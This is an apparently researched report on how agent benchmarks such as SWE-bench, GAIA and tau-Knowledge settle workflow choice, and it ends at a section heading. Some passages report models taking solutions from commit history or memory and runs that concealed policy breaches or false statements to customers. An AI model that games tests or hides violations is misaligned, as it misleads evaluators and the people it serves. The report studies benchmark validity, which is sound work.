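# Agent benchmarks and the choice of workflow: what SWE-bench, GAIA and AgentBench settle before the agent starts

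## Background: choosing a procedure and carrying it out

An agent benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for testing AI agents, which are language models that use tools such as a command line, a browser or a database over many steps. Testers run an agent on every task, score each attempt and publish the share that succeeded, called the pass rate. Three of the best-known benchmarks are SWE-bench, GAIA and AgentBench. SWE-bench's tasks come from reported problems in open-source software, GAIA is a set of questions for a general assistant, and AgentBench is a collection of environments such as an operating system and a database. Companies often take the scores as a sign of what an agent could do for them.

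Before an employee carries out a procedure, somebody has to recognize what kind of case has come in and choose the procedure that fits it. A test can easily leave this step out. If the task description already settles the choice, the pass rate measures how well the agent does a job that someone else has identified. Whether benchmarks do this, and how much it changes the scores, are empirical questions, and the answers may differ between benchmarks.

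Anthropic's 2024 guide *Building effective agents* distinguishes agents, in which the model directs its own steps and tool use, from "workflows", in which programmers have set the path in code. Most people use the word workflow more loosely, for the sequence of steps that is right for a given kind of case, no matter who decides on it. The looser sense, also called "procedure" here, is more useful for this report because an agent can follow a workflow that nobody has programmed.

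Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (January 2026) defines a task as a single test with set inputs and success criteria, and a grader as the logic that scores some aspect of the agent's performance. A grader can also be a person. The outcome is the state of things at the end of the attempt. If an agent writes that it has booked a flight, the outcome depends on whether the database holds a reservation. The task specification is everything the agent has at the start, meaning the instructions, files, tools, examples and answer format.

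### A lost card in five stages

A customer writes to a bank: I have lost my card, please freeze it.

*τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) builds a benchmark from requests like this one. The agent works for a fictional bank and talks to a customer played by a second language model. Its specification consists of general rules of conduct, 14 tools and a way to search 698 internal documents. Those documents contain the procedure for lost cards and the names of 51 more tools, which the agent can use only after finding their names. The grader compares the bank's final database with the state that correct handling would have produced.

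In one case, a customer who has lost a wallet asks the agent to freeze a card, but the bank's rules for that card and the transaction history require the agent to cancel it. An agent that freezes the card fails the task, even if it carries out the freeze without error.

It helps to split the work into five stages:

1. Recognise the kind of case. A mislaid card, a stolen card and a card with strange payments on it can all arrive as "please freeze my card".
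2. Choose the procedure, or see that none applies. The bank may have one procedure for a temporary freeze and another for cancelling and replacing a card. If a different bank issued the card, neither is any use.
3. Fill in the details: which card, what reason to record, where to send the new one.
4. Execute the steps in the right order.
5. Check the result, for instance by reading the card's status back from the database.

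Workflow selection consists of recognising and choosing. The other stages begin once the agent has a procedure, and an "execution" score usually covers all of them.

In real cases, the agent goes through the stages more than once. Shi and colleagues print an abbreviated transcript in which a customer thinks a wallet with two debit cards has gone missing. The agent freezes both cards, then asks about a credit card that the customer had forgotten, which also turns out to need replacing. Later the customer decides the wallet is lost and wants the debit cards cancelled. The agent has to search the rules again, and finds that one of the two accounts requires a 48-hour wait between closing a card and ordering a new one. The agent therefore chooses a procedure at least three times in one conversation, and the later choices depend on facts that were not available at the start.

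Still, the stages are worth separating, because agents can be good at one and bad at another. *CAi Copilot* (2026) compares several agents on 45 molecular-design tasks. Every one of them scored 95.56% on understanding the request, yet their averages over nine measures ran from 47.62% to 75.49%, and the agent that was best at breaking the task into parts had the lowest average of all. Recognition was clearly not what held these agents back. (All the tasks were molecular-design tasks, so there was perhaps not much to confuse them with.)

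Checking can also fail on its own. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that operate business software, describes a run in which Claude Opus 4.6 scored 80% and failed two checks. One failure was a genuine error by the agent, which dated a bill one day early. It noticed the mistake and tried to correct it, but moved on without confirming that the correction had worked. The paper also calculates that an agent that passes each of twelve checkpoints independently with probability 0.95 will pass all of them with probability 0.95¹², or about 0.54. An agent can therefore have a poor pass rate on long tasks even if it chooses the right procedure every time, so a low score alone is not evidence that it chooses badly.

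### Goals and workflows

"Fix this bug" is a goal because it specifies a result and leaves the steps open. A workflow would list the steps: reproduce the error, find the function that causes it, change this condition, run these tests. Instructions can also fall at many points between the two, though people who argue over whether benchmarks specify the agent's workflow sometimes treat these as the only possibilities.

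*Beyond State Machines* (Garigipati, Ayan and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with a mobile-network experiment. It defines a procedure as an ordered series of tool calls that matches what the user wants. The agents had to give a device on the network an internet address. For the device in the test, the correct series had three calls: authorise the device, look up its fixed address, and record the assignment. If the device had lacked a fixed address, the agent would have needed another call to allocate one, and if authorisation had failed, the procedure would have ended there. Any departure from the correct series counted as failure.

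The researchers varied where the procedure came from. In one arrangement, the request listed the tools and their order. In the other three, it gave only the desired outcome and a few parameters. The agent then had to pick the matching procedure from its standing instructions in the first of these, fetch it from an outside store in the second, and call a single tool that ran all the steps internally in the third. The three more capable models did well on this short task, and the fourth and smallest made most of the errors.

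So having to choose a procedure did little harm here, but the requests came close to naming the right one. Even when they left out the steps, they fixed the type of work by giving the job as address allocation and specifying the type of session the device needed.

Similarly, an agent told to "fix this bug" still has to find the cause and design the repair, which may be very hard, but it does not have to decide whether the report describes a bug. An engineer sorting through incoming reports might close one as a duplicate, ask the sender for more information, or reply that the software is working as intended. The instruction to fix the bug mostly rules out those options. Asking whether a benchmark supplies the workflow is therefore too coarse, and one can instead ask whether the specification has settled each of the five stages.

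Shi and colleagues write that agent benchmarks typically assume a fully specified set of tools. They add that even in τ-bench, the customer-service test on which they built theirs, the agent largely has its tools and procedures in advance. This claim is also their reason for building a new benchmark, and it needs to be checked for each benchmark.

### What a wrong choice costs

Suppose a tester runs the same tasks twice. In the supplied condition the agent starts with the right procedure, document or detail. In the choice condition it has to find or choose that item itself. Three probabilities connect the two pass rates:

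- *e* is the chance of success when the agent has the right procedure from the start.
- *q* is the chance that the agent, left to itself, chooses the right procedure.
- *w* is the chance that it succeeds anyway after a wrong choice.

With probability *q* the agent chooses correctly and then succeeds at the rate *e*. With probability 1 − *q* it chooses wrongly and succeeds at the rate *w*. So:

success in the choice condition ≈ *q*·*e* + (1 − *q*)·*w*

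If *e* = 0.80, *q* = 0.70 and *w* = 0.05, the right choices contribute 0.70 × 0.80 = 0.56 and the wrong ones 0.30 × 0.05 = 0.015, for an overall success rate of 0.575. Anyone who had seen only the supplied score of 80% would overstate the agent's success rate by 22.5 percentage points. If *q* rises to 0.95, the overall rate becomes 0.7625 and the gap shrinks to 3.75 points.

Subtracting the choice score from *e* gives the gap directly:

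gap ≈ (1 − *q*)·(*e* − *w*)

The gap between an agent's score with a supplied procedure and its score when it chooses its own is how often it chooses wrongly, times how much a wrong choice lowers the score. The supplied score is therefore a fair guide when the agent nearly always chooses well or, as is easier to overlook, when a wrong choice hardly matters.

Nobody seems to measure *w* directly, but runs in which the agent has no procedure give a rough idea of it. When Shi and colleagues took the document collection away, the average pass rate fell to about 2%. They attribute the remaining passes to two tasks that test whether the agent avoids inventing information. Those two tasks are 2% of the 97, so practically nothing else can have passed, and *w* is close to zero at a bank with its own private rules.

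The gap can be much smaller in technical work. In *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild*, Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026) tested agents with "skills", written packages of instructions, sometimes with code, that an agent can load for a type of task. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 55.4% of attempts when told to load every skill written for the task, and 35.4% with no skills. If those figures are used for *e* and *w*, a *q* of 0.70 produces a gap of only 6 points. This is probably because models learn a lot of public technical knowledge in training, while the rules of an invented bank don't appear in the training data.

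Having the wrong procedure may be worse than having none. Two other models in the skills experiment did slightly worse with loosely related skills from a public collection than with no skills, though the differences (2 points and 0.8 points, on 84 tasks) are small enough to be noise.

The value of *w* also depends on the grader. A grader that checks only the final state will pass an agent that skipped an identity check but got the refund right. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) re-examined successful τ-bench runs by three models and found that between 27% and 78% of them concealed a violation, such as a breach of policy or a false statement to the customer. A language model did most of the judging, and many of the violations did not involve choosing the wrong procedure. Even so, a lenient grader raises *w*, and with it the choice score, so the measured gap can be smaller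 than the one a bank would care about.

### Requests that fit no procedure

Every request so far has had a correct procedure. Real customers also ask for things the bank does not do, leave out facts it needs, or make contradictory demands. Such requests cannot appear in the supplied condition because there is no procedure to supply.

Suppose requests without a procedure make up 20% of the total, and the agent handles half of them correctly by declining, asking a question or passing the customer to a person. The first example then becomes 0.80 × 0.575 + 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.56, only 1.5 points lower than before. With *q* at 0.95, including these requests lowers the score from 0.7625 to 0.71, which is 9 points below the score when the procedure is supplied. Wrong choices account for 3 of those points and requests without a procedure for the other 6. As an agent gets better at choosing among procedures,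 failure to recognize that none applies accounts for the larger share of the remaining gap.

The problem is older than agents. *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction* (2019) tested programs that sorted customers' messages into 150 supported types. The paper calls unsupported requests "inevitable" because users do not know exactly what a system can do. The best program caught 66% of them.

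An agent faces a harder version, because the reason for not acting may only emerge several steps in. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. The tasks in each pair differ in one detail, which makes acting right in one and wrong in the other. An agent that always acts, or always refuses, gets no pairs right. On average, the models were correct on 80.6% of the tasks where they should act and 59.1% of those where they should hold back, so the "half" in the worked example is plausible. A model's second score can't be inferred from its first. Gemini 3 Flash scored 91.7% and 43.6%, while Claude Opus 4.7 scored 76.5% and 79.0%. Within a model, success on the acting task in a pair was associated with a very slightly lower chance of correctly holding back on the other.

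Missing the warning sign explains only part of this, because an agent can have all the evidence it needs to recognise the case and still fail to act on it. Where the sign emerged during the work, 74% of the failures came after a tool had returned it and the agent went ahead anyway. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) reports much the same for coding agents facing an obstacle they could not remove. After collecting evidence of the obstacle, they made another 38.9 tool calls on average, and only 20.3% of them stopped within ten steps.

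Stopping at once is also a mistake. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) uses the term "investigated non-action" for what a competent worker does when no action is due, which is to find out enough to establish why and then leave things alone. A clerk who refuses a refund before opening the account has not handled the case correctly, even if the refund was never due.

### What the formula assumes

The formula assumes that each request has one right procedure, which was true by design in the network experiment. Many other tasks can be done well in several ways. Anthropic advises testers to grade what the agent produced rather than how it got there, because agents regularly find valid approaches that the designers had not thought of. In those cases it is inaccurate to call the agent's procedure a "wrong choice", and *w* can be nearly as high as *e*.

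Choices can also be partly right. In the experiment on skills by Liu and colleagues, Claude's pass rate was 51.2% when it could decide which skills to load. Solving the formula with the earlier figures gives a *q* of 0.79. Yet Claude loaded all of the relevant skills in only 49% of its runs, and at least one skill in 62%. Presumably it skipped some that it did not need, or got most of the benefit from one skill out of several, and in either case *q* summarizes something more complicated than a single choice.

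The other assumption is that an agent executes a procedure equally well whether it was given the procedure or chose it. An agent that searched for its procedure may execute it better because it read useful background on the way, or worse because it filled its working memory with irrelevant pages. Shi and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro passed about 33% of attempts when given only the necessary documents, but about 12% when given the entire collection, which included those documents. Some of the drop must come from failing to pick out the right pages, which is a failure of choice. Some may also come from working among irrelevant pages, which would be a failure of execution, and the comparison cannot separate the two.

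### Measuring the gap

To measure how choosing a procedure affects a model's score, researchers should run the same model on the same tasks, in the same surrounding software, and change only the information supplied. Comparing a high score on one benchmark with a low score on another does not isolate this effect, because the tasks differ in length, subject and strictness of grading. In the skills experiment, each model ran in its own software, and Kimi K2.5 loaded skills in 86% of runs against Claude's 62%, a difference that Liu and colleagues attribute largely to the software. Comparisons within each model are still sound. Claude's score fell by 4.2 points when it had to choose skills instead of being given them, while Kimi's barely changed (38.5% supplied, 38.9% chosen).

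Shi and colleagues test their differences this way. For each model and task, they subtract the score under one condition from the score under the other. They average these differences and resample them many times to see whether chance could have produced the result. The subtraction largely cancels out a task's difficulty, because a hard task is hard under both conditions.

It takes less work to grade each stage separately, using the record of a single run. *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025) does this with language-model judges. One judge scores the plan and is told to disregard how the agent carried it out, while another scores the choice of tools. This method can locate a fault, but to find out whether the agent would have succeeded with a better plan, someone has to supply that plan and run the task again.

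The documents that Shi and colleagues supply contain product facts and tool names as well as the procedure, so their gap reflects the loss of all three. *A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills* (2026) distinguishes retrieval, which narrows a large collection to a few candidates, from selection, which decides which candidate to use. An agent that never finds the lost-card policy will get the same score as one that finds it but follows the freezing instructions instead, although a bank would fix the two problems in different ways.

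## What SWE-bench gives the agent

SWE-bench takes its test questions from the history of open-source software projects. Programmers keep a project's code in a repository, which stores every saved change (a "commit"). Users report bugs and request features by opening an "issue" on the project's public page. Anyone who wants to change the code submits a "pull request", and the project's maintainers decide whether to merge it. When a merged pull request resolves an issue, SWE-bench can use the issue as the question and the code change as the reference answer. Programmers often add tests along with a fix, and these can be used to mark the agent's answer.

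### From 90,000 pull requests to 2,294 tasks

To build *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python repositories, including the web framework Django and the plotting library Matplotlib. They kept a pull request only if the maintainers had merged it, its text linked it to an issue, as in "fixes #24", and it changed the project's tests. This left 11,407 candidates.

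Next the researchers installed each project as it stood before the pull request, added the new tests, and ran them twice, once without the fix and once with it. They kept a candidate only if at least one test failed the first time and passed the second. About half the candidates were lost because some part of this process would not install or run. The researchers also removed tasks whose tests called a function or class that the fix itself had introduced, since nobody could guess its name from the issue. This left 2,294 tasks, about one for every forty pull requests.

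The agent starts with the text of the issue, which averages 195 words, and the whole repository as it was before the fix, which averages 438,000 lines of code. It has to produce a patch, a file listing the lines to remove and add. The grader applies the patch and runs hidden tests. The tests that failed before the fix must now pass, and the tests that already passed (a median of 51 per task) must still pass, to check that the patch hasn't broken something else.

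### What the filter settles

SWE-bench's filter settles nearly all of the choice of workflow before the agent starts. For every issue in the benchmark, the maintainers wanted something changed, the right response is to change the code, and the agent already has the right repository at the right commit. Every task has a test that fails on the unmodified code, so a patch that changes nothing always fails. An agent therefore loses no points for answering every report with a code edit.

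Starting from pull requests matters at least as much as the filters. A report that the maintainers closed as a duplicate, or as a misunderstanding of how the software should behave, normally has no merged pull request attached. Such reports were therefore missing before the filtering began, as were most of those that nobody could reproduce. The published counts are of pull requests, so they don't show how many reports ended in one of these ways.

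SWE-bench's selection process removes only some vague reports. An issue can still qualify if a maintainer had to ask the reporter questions to learn what was wrong before fixing it. SWE-bench stores the comments written before the fix in a separate "hints" field, and the paper's experiments leave them out. The agent may therefore get a report that a human would ask questions about, but it has nobody to ask.

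### What the agent still has to do

SWE-bench doesn't give the agent a list of steps. The original prompt contained the issue, some code, an example of the patch format and a request for a patch. The research institute Epoch AI runs a later version of the benchmark. Its page on this, *SWE-bench Verified*, describes a prompt that gives the issue, the repository, the available tools, a limit on how much text the model may process and an instruction not to change the tests. The agent decides whether to reproduce the bug first, where to look and when to stop.

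The agent has to locate the fault, work out its cause and design a repair. The repair is usually short. The median reference solution changes about 15 lines in a single function, but finding those lines and changing them correctly are both hard. In one issue, a user reported that Sphinx, a documentation generator, formats a section wrongly when a certain setting is on, and included the code that seemed to be at fault. SWE-Llama, a model the researchers trained for this kind of work, edited the right function but made it behave as if the setting were always on. The edit failed a hidden test that ran with the setting off.

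How much diagnosis is left to the agent depends on the person who wrote the report. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, show an issue from SymPy, an algebra library, whose text proposes a fix close to the one the maintainers merged. Other researchers have called such cases "solution leaks" and count them against the benchmark. Brand and Denain disagree, because many projects ask reporters to suggest a fix and a working programmer would see the suggestion too. They seem right that such tasks are realistic, but the hint still leaves the agent less to diagnose, so a pass is weaker evidence of diagnostic skill than a pass on a report that only describes a symptom.

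### An early test of supplied information

In 2023 Jimenez and colleagues measured how much it helps a model to know where the fault is. In their main comparison, a search program ranked the repository's files by how well their words matched the issue and put as many as would fit into the prompt. The model then answered once, rather than working as an agent that could explore the repository or run code. Claude 2 did best, solving 1.96% of the tasks.

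The researchers then replaced the search results with the files that the reference solution had edited, and the score rose to 4.8%. When they showed only the edited lines in those files and 15 lines on either side, it rose to 5.9%. ChatGPT-3.5, a weaker model, scored 0.17% with the search results, 0.52% with the full files and 1.09% with the shortened files.

The formula for supplied and choice conditions fits the first step fairly well, if the search program's selection of files counts as the choice. With the shortest prompts, which gave Claude 2 its best result, the search found at least one of the right files in 35% of tasks. If Claude 2 solved 4.8% of those tasks, its rate when the right files were supplied, and none of the others, it would score 0.35 × 4.8%, or about 1.7%, close to the actual 1.96%.

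With the longest prompts, the calculation breaks down. The search then found at least one right file in 58% of tasks, which predicts a score of 2.8%, but Claude 2 scored only 1.22%. Retrieval had improved and the result had got worse, so the extra irrelevant code must itself have done harm. (Shi and colleagues could not separate these two effects in their bank experiment. Here they moved in opposite directions.)

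Locating the fault was worth only three or four points, but that doesn't make it a small part of the job. Claude 2 failed 94% of the tasks even when the prompt contained little beyond the lines to edit, so looking in the wrong place could lower its score by six points at most. Today's agents are far better at writing fixes and also do their own searching, and the 2023 figures are of little use for estimating how often they look in the wrong place.

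### Removing the unclear tasks

Many of the 2,294 tasks turned out to be unfair. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that 93 software developers reviewed 1,699 of them. Three developers rated each task on how vague the issue was and whether the hidden tests might reject a valid solution. OpenAI discarded a task if any of the three found a serious problem. By this strict rule, 38.3% of the reviewed tasks had descriptions that were too vague and 61.1% had tests that might be unfair. OpenAI discarded about 68% in total and chose 500 of the rest, keeping as many of the longer tasks as possible.

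One of OpenAI's examples of the problem comes from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. A user notices that a function accepts a setting called "copy" but ignores it, and asks whether they have missed something. An agent has to decide whether this is a bug and, if so, whether to make the setting work, remove it, or keep it with a warning that it will be removed. The maintainers discussed it and chose the warning. The hidden test requires that warning with their exact wording, but the agent cannot see the discussion.

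These tasks are about as close as SWE-bench comes to workflow selection, since the right course depends on what kind of case the report describes. But they are useless as a test of selection, because the issue doesn't contain what the agent would need to choose well. Removing them was reasonable and made the benchmark fairer, but it also removed cases in which a programmer would have had to ask someone.

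GPT-4o scored 16% on the original benchmark and 33.2% on the new set, SWE-bench Verified. The remaining tasks were easier on average, but OpenAI found that scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as we would expect if many of the discarded tasks were nearly impossible.

The 500 tasks cover a narrow range of work. According to Brand and Denain, 87% are bug fixes, and reviewers estimated that an engineer who knew the code could finish 91% of the tasks in less than an hour. Nearly half come from Django. Brand and Denain call the tasks a somewhat biased sample of real programming, with clearly written issues and unambiguous solutions.

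When the tasks are this uniform, the software around the model can supply the workflow even though the prompt does not. GPT-4o scored 23% with SWE-agent, which lets the model choose each action, and 33.2% with Agentless, which takes it through a fixed sequence of finding the fault, writing a repair and checking it. In Anthropic's terms, Agentless is a workflow, not an agent. The two programs differ in other ways too, so the fixed sequence may not account for the whole ten-point difference. But a single sequence can only do well if it fits nearly every task. When Scale AI, a company that sells data and tests to AI developers, tried Agentless on tasks that required edits to several files, it did so badly that the researchers went back to SWE-agent.

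### Requirements that the agent cannot see

By early 2026 the best score on SWE-bench Verified was 80.9%, and progress had slowed. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138, despite the earlier screening.

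In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required implementation details that the issue didn't specify. For example, Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, has a companion program that draws diagrams of a codebase. A user asked for the diagrams to use type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of value a variable holds. The programmer who did the work named a function "get_annotation", and the hidden tests import it by that name, which doesn't appear in the issue. An agent that correctly adds type hints to the diagrams will still fail if it gives its function a different name.

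Jimenez and colleagues designed one of their filters to exclude such tasks by checking for import errors in the test results from before the fix, but the pylint task got through.

In another 18.8%, the tests covered more than the issue did. For example, a SymPy pull request fixed three separate problems with one function. The task description covers only one of them, but the tests check all three. OpenAI saw models fix the described problem and then fail the tests for the other two.

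The audit covered tasks that a strong model had trouble with, so 59.4% does not estimate the rate for the whole benchmark. It corresponds to 82 tasks, or 16% of the 500. Brand and Denain had earlier put the error rate at 5% to 10%, after inspecting 40 tasks that none of the five leading systems could solve. If all 82 tasks were impossible for an agent with only the issue and the code, such an agent could not score above 84%, and the best systems were already close to that score.

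Most of these flaws concern details, such as a name or the wording of a message. The agent in the pylint task understood what kind of job it had and did it. Its failure lowers the score but shows nothing about its ability to choose a procedure and little about its ability to program.

### Solutions that the model has seen before

A model can pass an otherwise impossible task if it has memorized the answer. All 12 repositories are public, and developers train models on public code. OpenAI began to suspect memorization when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI's reviewers had considered almost impossible. The hidden tests for one task require a new Django parameter called "edit_only", which the issue does not clearly ask for. GPT-5.2 recalled in its written reasoning that Django had added a parameter of that name around version 4.1.

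To see how common this was, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about each task. GPT-5 was given the reference solution and had 15 turns to draw it out, and a judge model checked the strongest cases to make sure GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much. All three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, could reproduce the original fix or details of the issue for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so from only a task's ID number.

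Such coaxing proves only that the memory exists. The "edit_only" case is better evidence that a model uses it in an ordinary attempt. The 31 tasks account for 6.2 percentage points on a 500-task benchmark, which roughly indicates how much memory could raise a score, though GPT-5.2 may have solved some of them by a lucky guess.

There was less cause for concern in 2023. Jimenez and colleagues compared tasks from before 2023 with tasks from that year onward, and Claude 2 solved 4.87% of the older ones and 4.23% of the newer ones. They took the small difference as a sign that models were not simply reproducing later versions of the code. With so few tasks solved, though, the comparison was unlikely to detect a small effect.

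The agent can find the fix in the repository's history if whoever sets up the test leaves in the commits made after the issue. Epoch AI deletes those commits and cuts off the internet.

Hidden requirements make scores too low and memorized solutions make them too high, but the two errors don't cancel out because they affect different models. A model fails a task with a hidden requirement unless it remembers the fix from its training data, so these unfair tasks favor models that have seen the answers. A lead of a few points may mean only that one model's training data included more of Django's release notes. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified for this reason and recommended SWE-Bench Pro.

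### SWE-Bench Pro

Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) at Scale AI built *SWE-Bench Pro* to try to make the tasks harder and the grading fairer. It has 1,865 tasks from 41 repositories, and the reference solutions average 107 lines across four files. To keep the answers out of training data, the team used code bought from start-ups and public code whose licenses make it awkward for companies to train on.

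To make hidden requirements explicit, each prompt contains a problem statement, a list of requirements based on the hidden tests and, where necessary, the names of the functions and classes that the tests use. One task comes from Open Library, a site that aims to have a page for every book. The issue is a request to use Google Books as a backup source when Amazon has no data on a book. The requirements specify the file to change, the function to add and the two settings that must both be on before the backup may run. They also specify that the code must record a warning and skip the book if Google Books returns more than one match.

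Deng and colleagues point out that the requirements describe behavior and never include code. But the agent no longer has to decide where the new function belongs, or whether to guess when there are two matches. SWE-Bench Pro therefore involves more programming than SWE-bench Verified but leaves fewer decisions open. The paper says that the benchmark measures whether a model can build something from a detailed description, not whether it can resolve an ambiguity.

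Without the requirements and the names, GPT-5's score fell from 25.9% to 8.4% and Claude Opus 4.1's from 22.7% to 8.2%. Deng and colleagues attribute the drop to the tests, which accept only a narrow range of solutions and so reject good work that uses other names. An agent can therefore fail because it decided badly or because it decided well but differently, and the scores don't show which.

SWE-Bench Pro did not last long as the standard. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published in July 2026, reports that the best score on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated screen flagged 286 suspicious tasks. After agents investigated them, a researcher judged 200 broken, while a separate group of engineers judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken and withdrew its recommendation.

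Some flaws lower scores. The tests may be too strict, or the prompt may mislead the agent or omit something the tests check. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives an example from Open Library in which the description specifies one space but the hidden test expects two, so an agent that follows the instructions fails. Other flaws raise scores because the tests check too little, so incomplete fixes pass.

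Both kinds must be at work. If 30% of the tasks are broken, an agent that solved only the sound tasks, and all of them, would score 70%. The best score was 80.3%, so at least 10 of those points came from broken tasks. The figure is about 8 points with the lower count of 200 broken tasks and about 14 with the higher count of 249. Those points could come from weak tests, memory, lucky guesses or copying. The Decoder reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro in June after finding that some models took the solution from the project's commit history.

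### The benchmarks that took over

When OpenAI launched a new model in September 2026, its *GPT-6 Astra* reported coding results from Terminal-Bench 4.0, DeepSWE, FrontierCode, an internal test and a combined index, but not from any version of SWE-bench. Artificial Analysis (2026) ranks coding agents on Terminal-Bench, DeepSWE and a question-answering test called SWE-Atlas-QnA. Some companies no longer use public tests for their own decisions. According to Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*, Cursor, which makes a coding agent, built a private test after public scores stopped matching what developers thought of the models.

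DeepSWE is the benchmark most similar to SWE-bench. It has 113 tasks on 91 open-source repositories. Epoch AI explains that DeepSWE's makers wrote the tasks from scratch and never contributed the solutions to the projects, so there is no published fix for a model to remember. The prompts are short. *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* quotes one that asks for a small programming language to support a step size when slicing arrays and strings. The solutions have about five and a half times as many lines as those in SWE-Bench Pro.

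A short prompt is fair here because the tests check only what the program does. According to Harbor, a site that hosts the tasks, the grader accepts any solution that behaves correctly, whatever its functions are called. SWE-Bench Pro addresses the pylint problem by telling the agent what the tests require, which takes decisions away from it. DeepSWE instead uses tests that require less, so the agent still makes those decisions. DeepSWE's approach is more work for the people who write the tests, but it better measures whether an agent can design something.

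GPT-6 Astra scored 74.1% on DeepSWE in OpenAI's own runs and 68% in runs by Artificial Analysis. Every task in both sets of runs was a change that somebody had already decided to make.

A prompt can also contain advice on how to work that would suit almost any programming task. For FrontierCode, OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra extra instructions to read the repository's guidelines, reuse existing code and "avoid unrelated cleanup and unnecessary complexity". OpenAI says the model gets similar instructions in Codex, its coding product. If so, the instructions do not inflate the score as a prediction of how well the model will perform for Codex users, but the score might be too high for someone who uses the model without them.

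Longer tasks do not necessarily leave more to the agent's judgment. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) has 69 tasks in which the agent carries out a series of large requests, each building on the code it wrote for the last. A single request may take hours. The agent has to work with its own earlier design decisions, which is new, but each request is based on an existing "source of truth" where the agent can look up what to build.

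ProgramBench leaves the most design choices to the agent, which decides nearly everything about how to build the program. The agent gets a working program and its documentation, but not its source code, and has to write a program that behaves the same way. It can run the original as often as it likes to see what the new program should do, so the goal is completely fixed. When *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* appeared, Claude Opus 4.7 had the best result, passing at least 95% of the tests for 3% of the programs.

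ITBench-AA is the only one of these in which the agent's main job is to recognize the kind of case. The agent reads the alerts, logs and settings from a computer system that has gone wrong, and gives a diagnosis instead of a patch. In one of the 59 incidents, seven alerts report high error rates because people had taken servers offline for maintenance. Claude Opus 4.7 led here too, with 46.7%. The task ends with the diagnosis, but an operator would still need to decide whether to bring the servers back, warn the users or wait for the maintenance to finish.

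## What GAIA and AgentBench give the agent

SWE-bench's filters keep only reports that led to a change in the code. GAIA and AgentBench cover many more kinds of work, from reading spreadsheets to shopping, so their tasks might leave an agent more choices. Enough of both benchmarks' tasks and prompts are public to check whether they do.

### A question about two astronauts

*GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) presents 466 questions that are easy to understand but tedious to answer. Each has one correct answer, which is a number, a few words or a short list. To find it, an agent may have to browse the web, read a file or run some code. The questions have three levels of difficulty, based roughly on how many steps and tools their writers needed to answer them.

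One of the 75 questions at Level 3, the hardest, begins with NASA's Astronomy Picture of the Day for 21 January 2006. The picture shows two astronauts, one of whom looks much smaller than the other. NASA recruits astronauts in groups, and the agent has to find out who in the smaller astronaut's group had spent the least time in space as of August 2023. It must give that person's last name and the number of minutes they had spent in space.

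The question's wording rules out nearly every way two careful people could reach different answers. It specifies the picture, the cut-off date, rounding to the nearest minute and the punctuation of the answer. It also excludes astronauts who never flew, who would otherwise have the least time in space.

The question does not specify a method. The agent has to open the picture's page, work out who the smaller astronaut is, find that person's group, list the members, look up how long each of them spent in space, and compare the times. It can study the photograph or read the caption, and it has to decide where to look for flight times. But the question suggests an order, because each part depends on the one before it, and an agent that follows that order has a workable plan.

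The correct answer is "White; 5876", or a little over four days. (Mialon and colleagues print it without the comma for thousands that the question requires. Their grader standardizes answers somewhat before comparing them, which presumably takes care of this.)

If the wording does suggest a plan, agents should seldom plan badly on GAIA, and some evidence suggests that they don't. *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* sorts 281 errors that experts found in 59 GAIA runs, counting some errors under several causes. Only 14 concerned the quality of the plan, while 104 concerned the choice of a tool for a step and 128 the way the agent used a tool. The experts rated 73 of the 104 tool-choice errors as high-impact, against 3 of the 14 planning errors. All the runs came from one agent system, which makes an explicit plan before it starts. Because a run can contain errors and still end in the right answer,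 the counts don't show how many points were lost to each kind of error. They do suggest that the choices agents get wrong on GAIA are mostly about individual steps within a sound plan.

### Making sure there is only one answer

GAIA's question writers had to base each question on a reliable source, such as Wikipedia, and make sure the answer was unambiguous and would not change over time. Two more annotators then answered each question independently. The question was valid if both agreed with the writer, or if one agreed and the other had made a mistake.

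Of 623 new questions written for GAIA, 68% passed review unchanged, but only 47% of those at Level 3 did. The team repaired or removed the others. The finished benchmark has 466 questions, so it leaves out at least 157 of the 623.

Mialon and colleagues describe a typical fault, in which a question relies on a web page without specifying the version, and different versions lead to different answers. Adding the date fixes the question. Such repairs make the test fairer, and each one also settles a detail that the agent would otherwise have had to settle itself. OpenAI's screening of SWE-bench had a similar effect, except that OpenAI discarded unclear tasks instead of rewriting them.

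GAIA's human baseline is 92%, the annotators' success rate on the valid questions. This figure is slightly inflated, because a question counted as valid only if at least one of the two annotators got it right.

The added detail can make the questions sound odd, because people would usually ask something simpler. One question comes with a photograph of a pint of ice cream. The agent has to calculate how far its butterfat content is above or below the US federal standard, as reported by Wikipedia in 2020, and give the result to one decimal place with a plus or minus sign.

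Mialon and colleagues acknowledge that in practice "a user would ask an under-specified question", and that a useful assistant would cite its sources or rely on the most trustworthy one. They left this out of GAIA because it is hard to grade. Asking what the user meant would be another good response, but GAIA has no user to ask. A later benchmark, Gaia2, includes unclear and incomplete instructions, according to Meta's *Gaia2 Leaderboard*.

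### Grading the answer and ignoring the route

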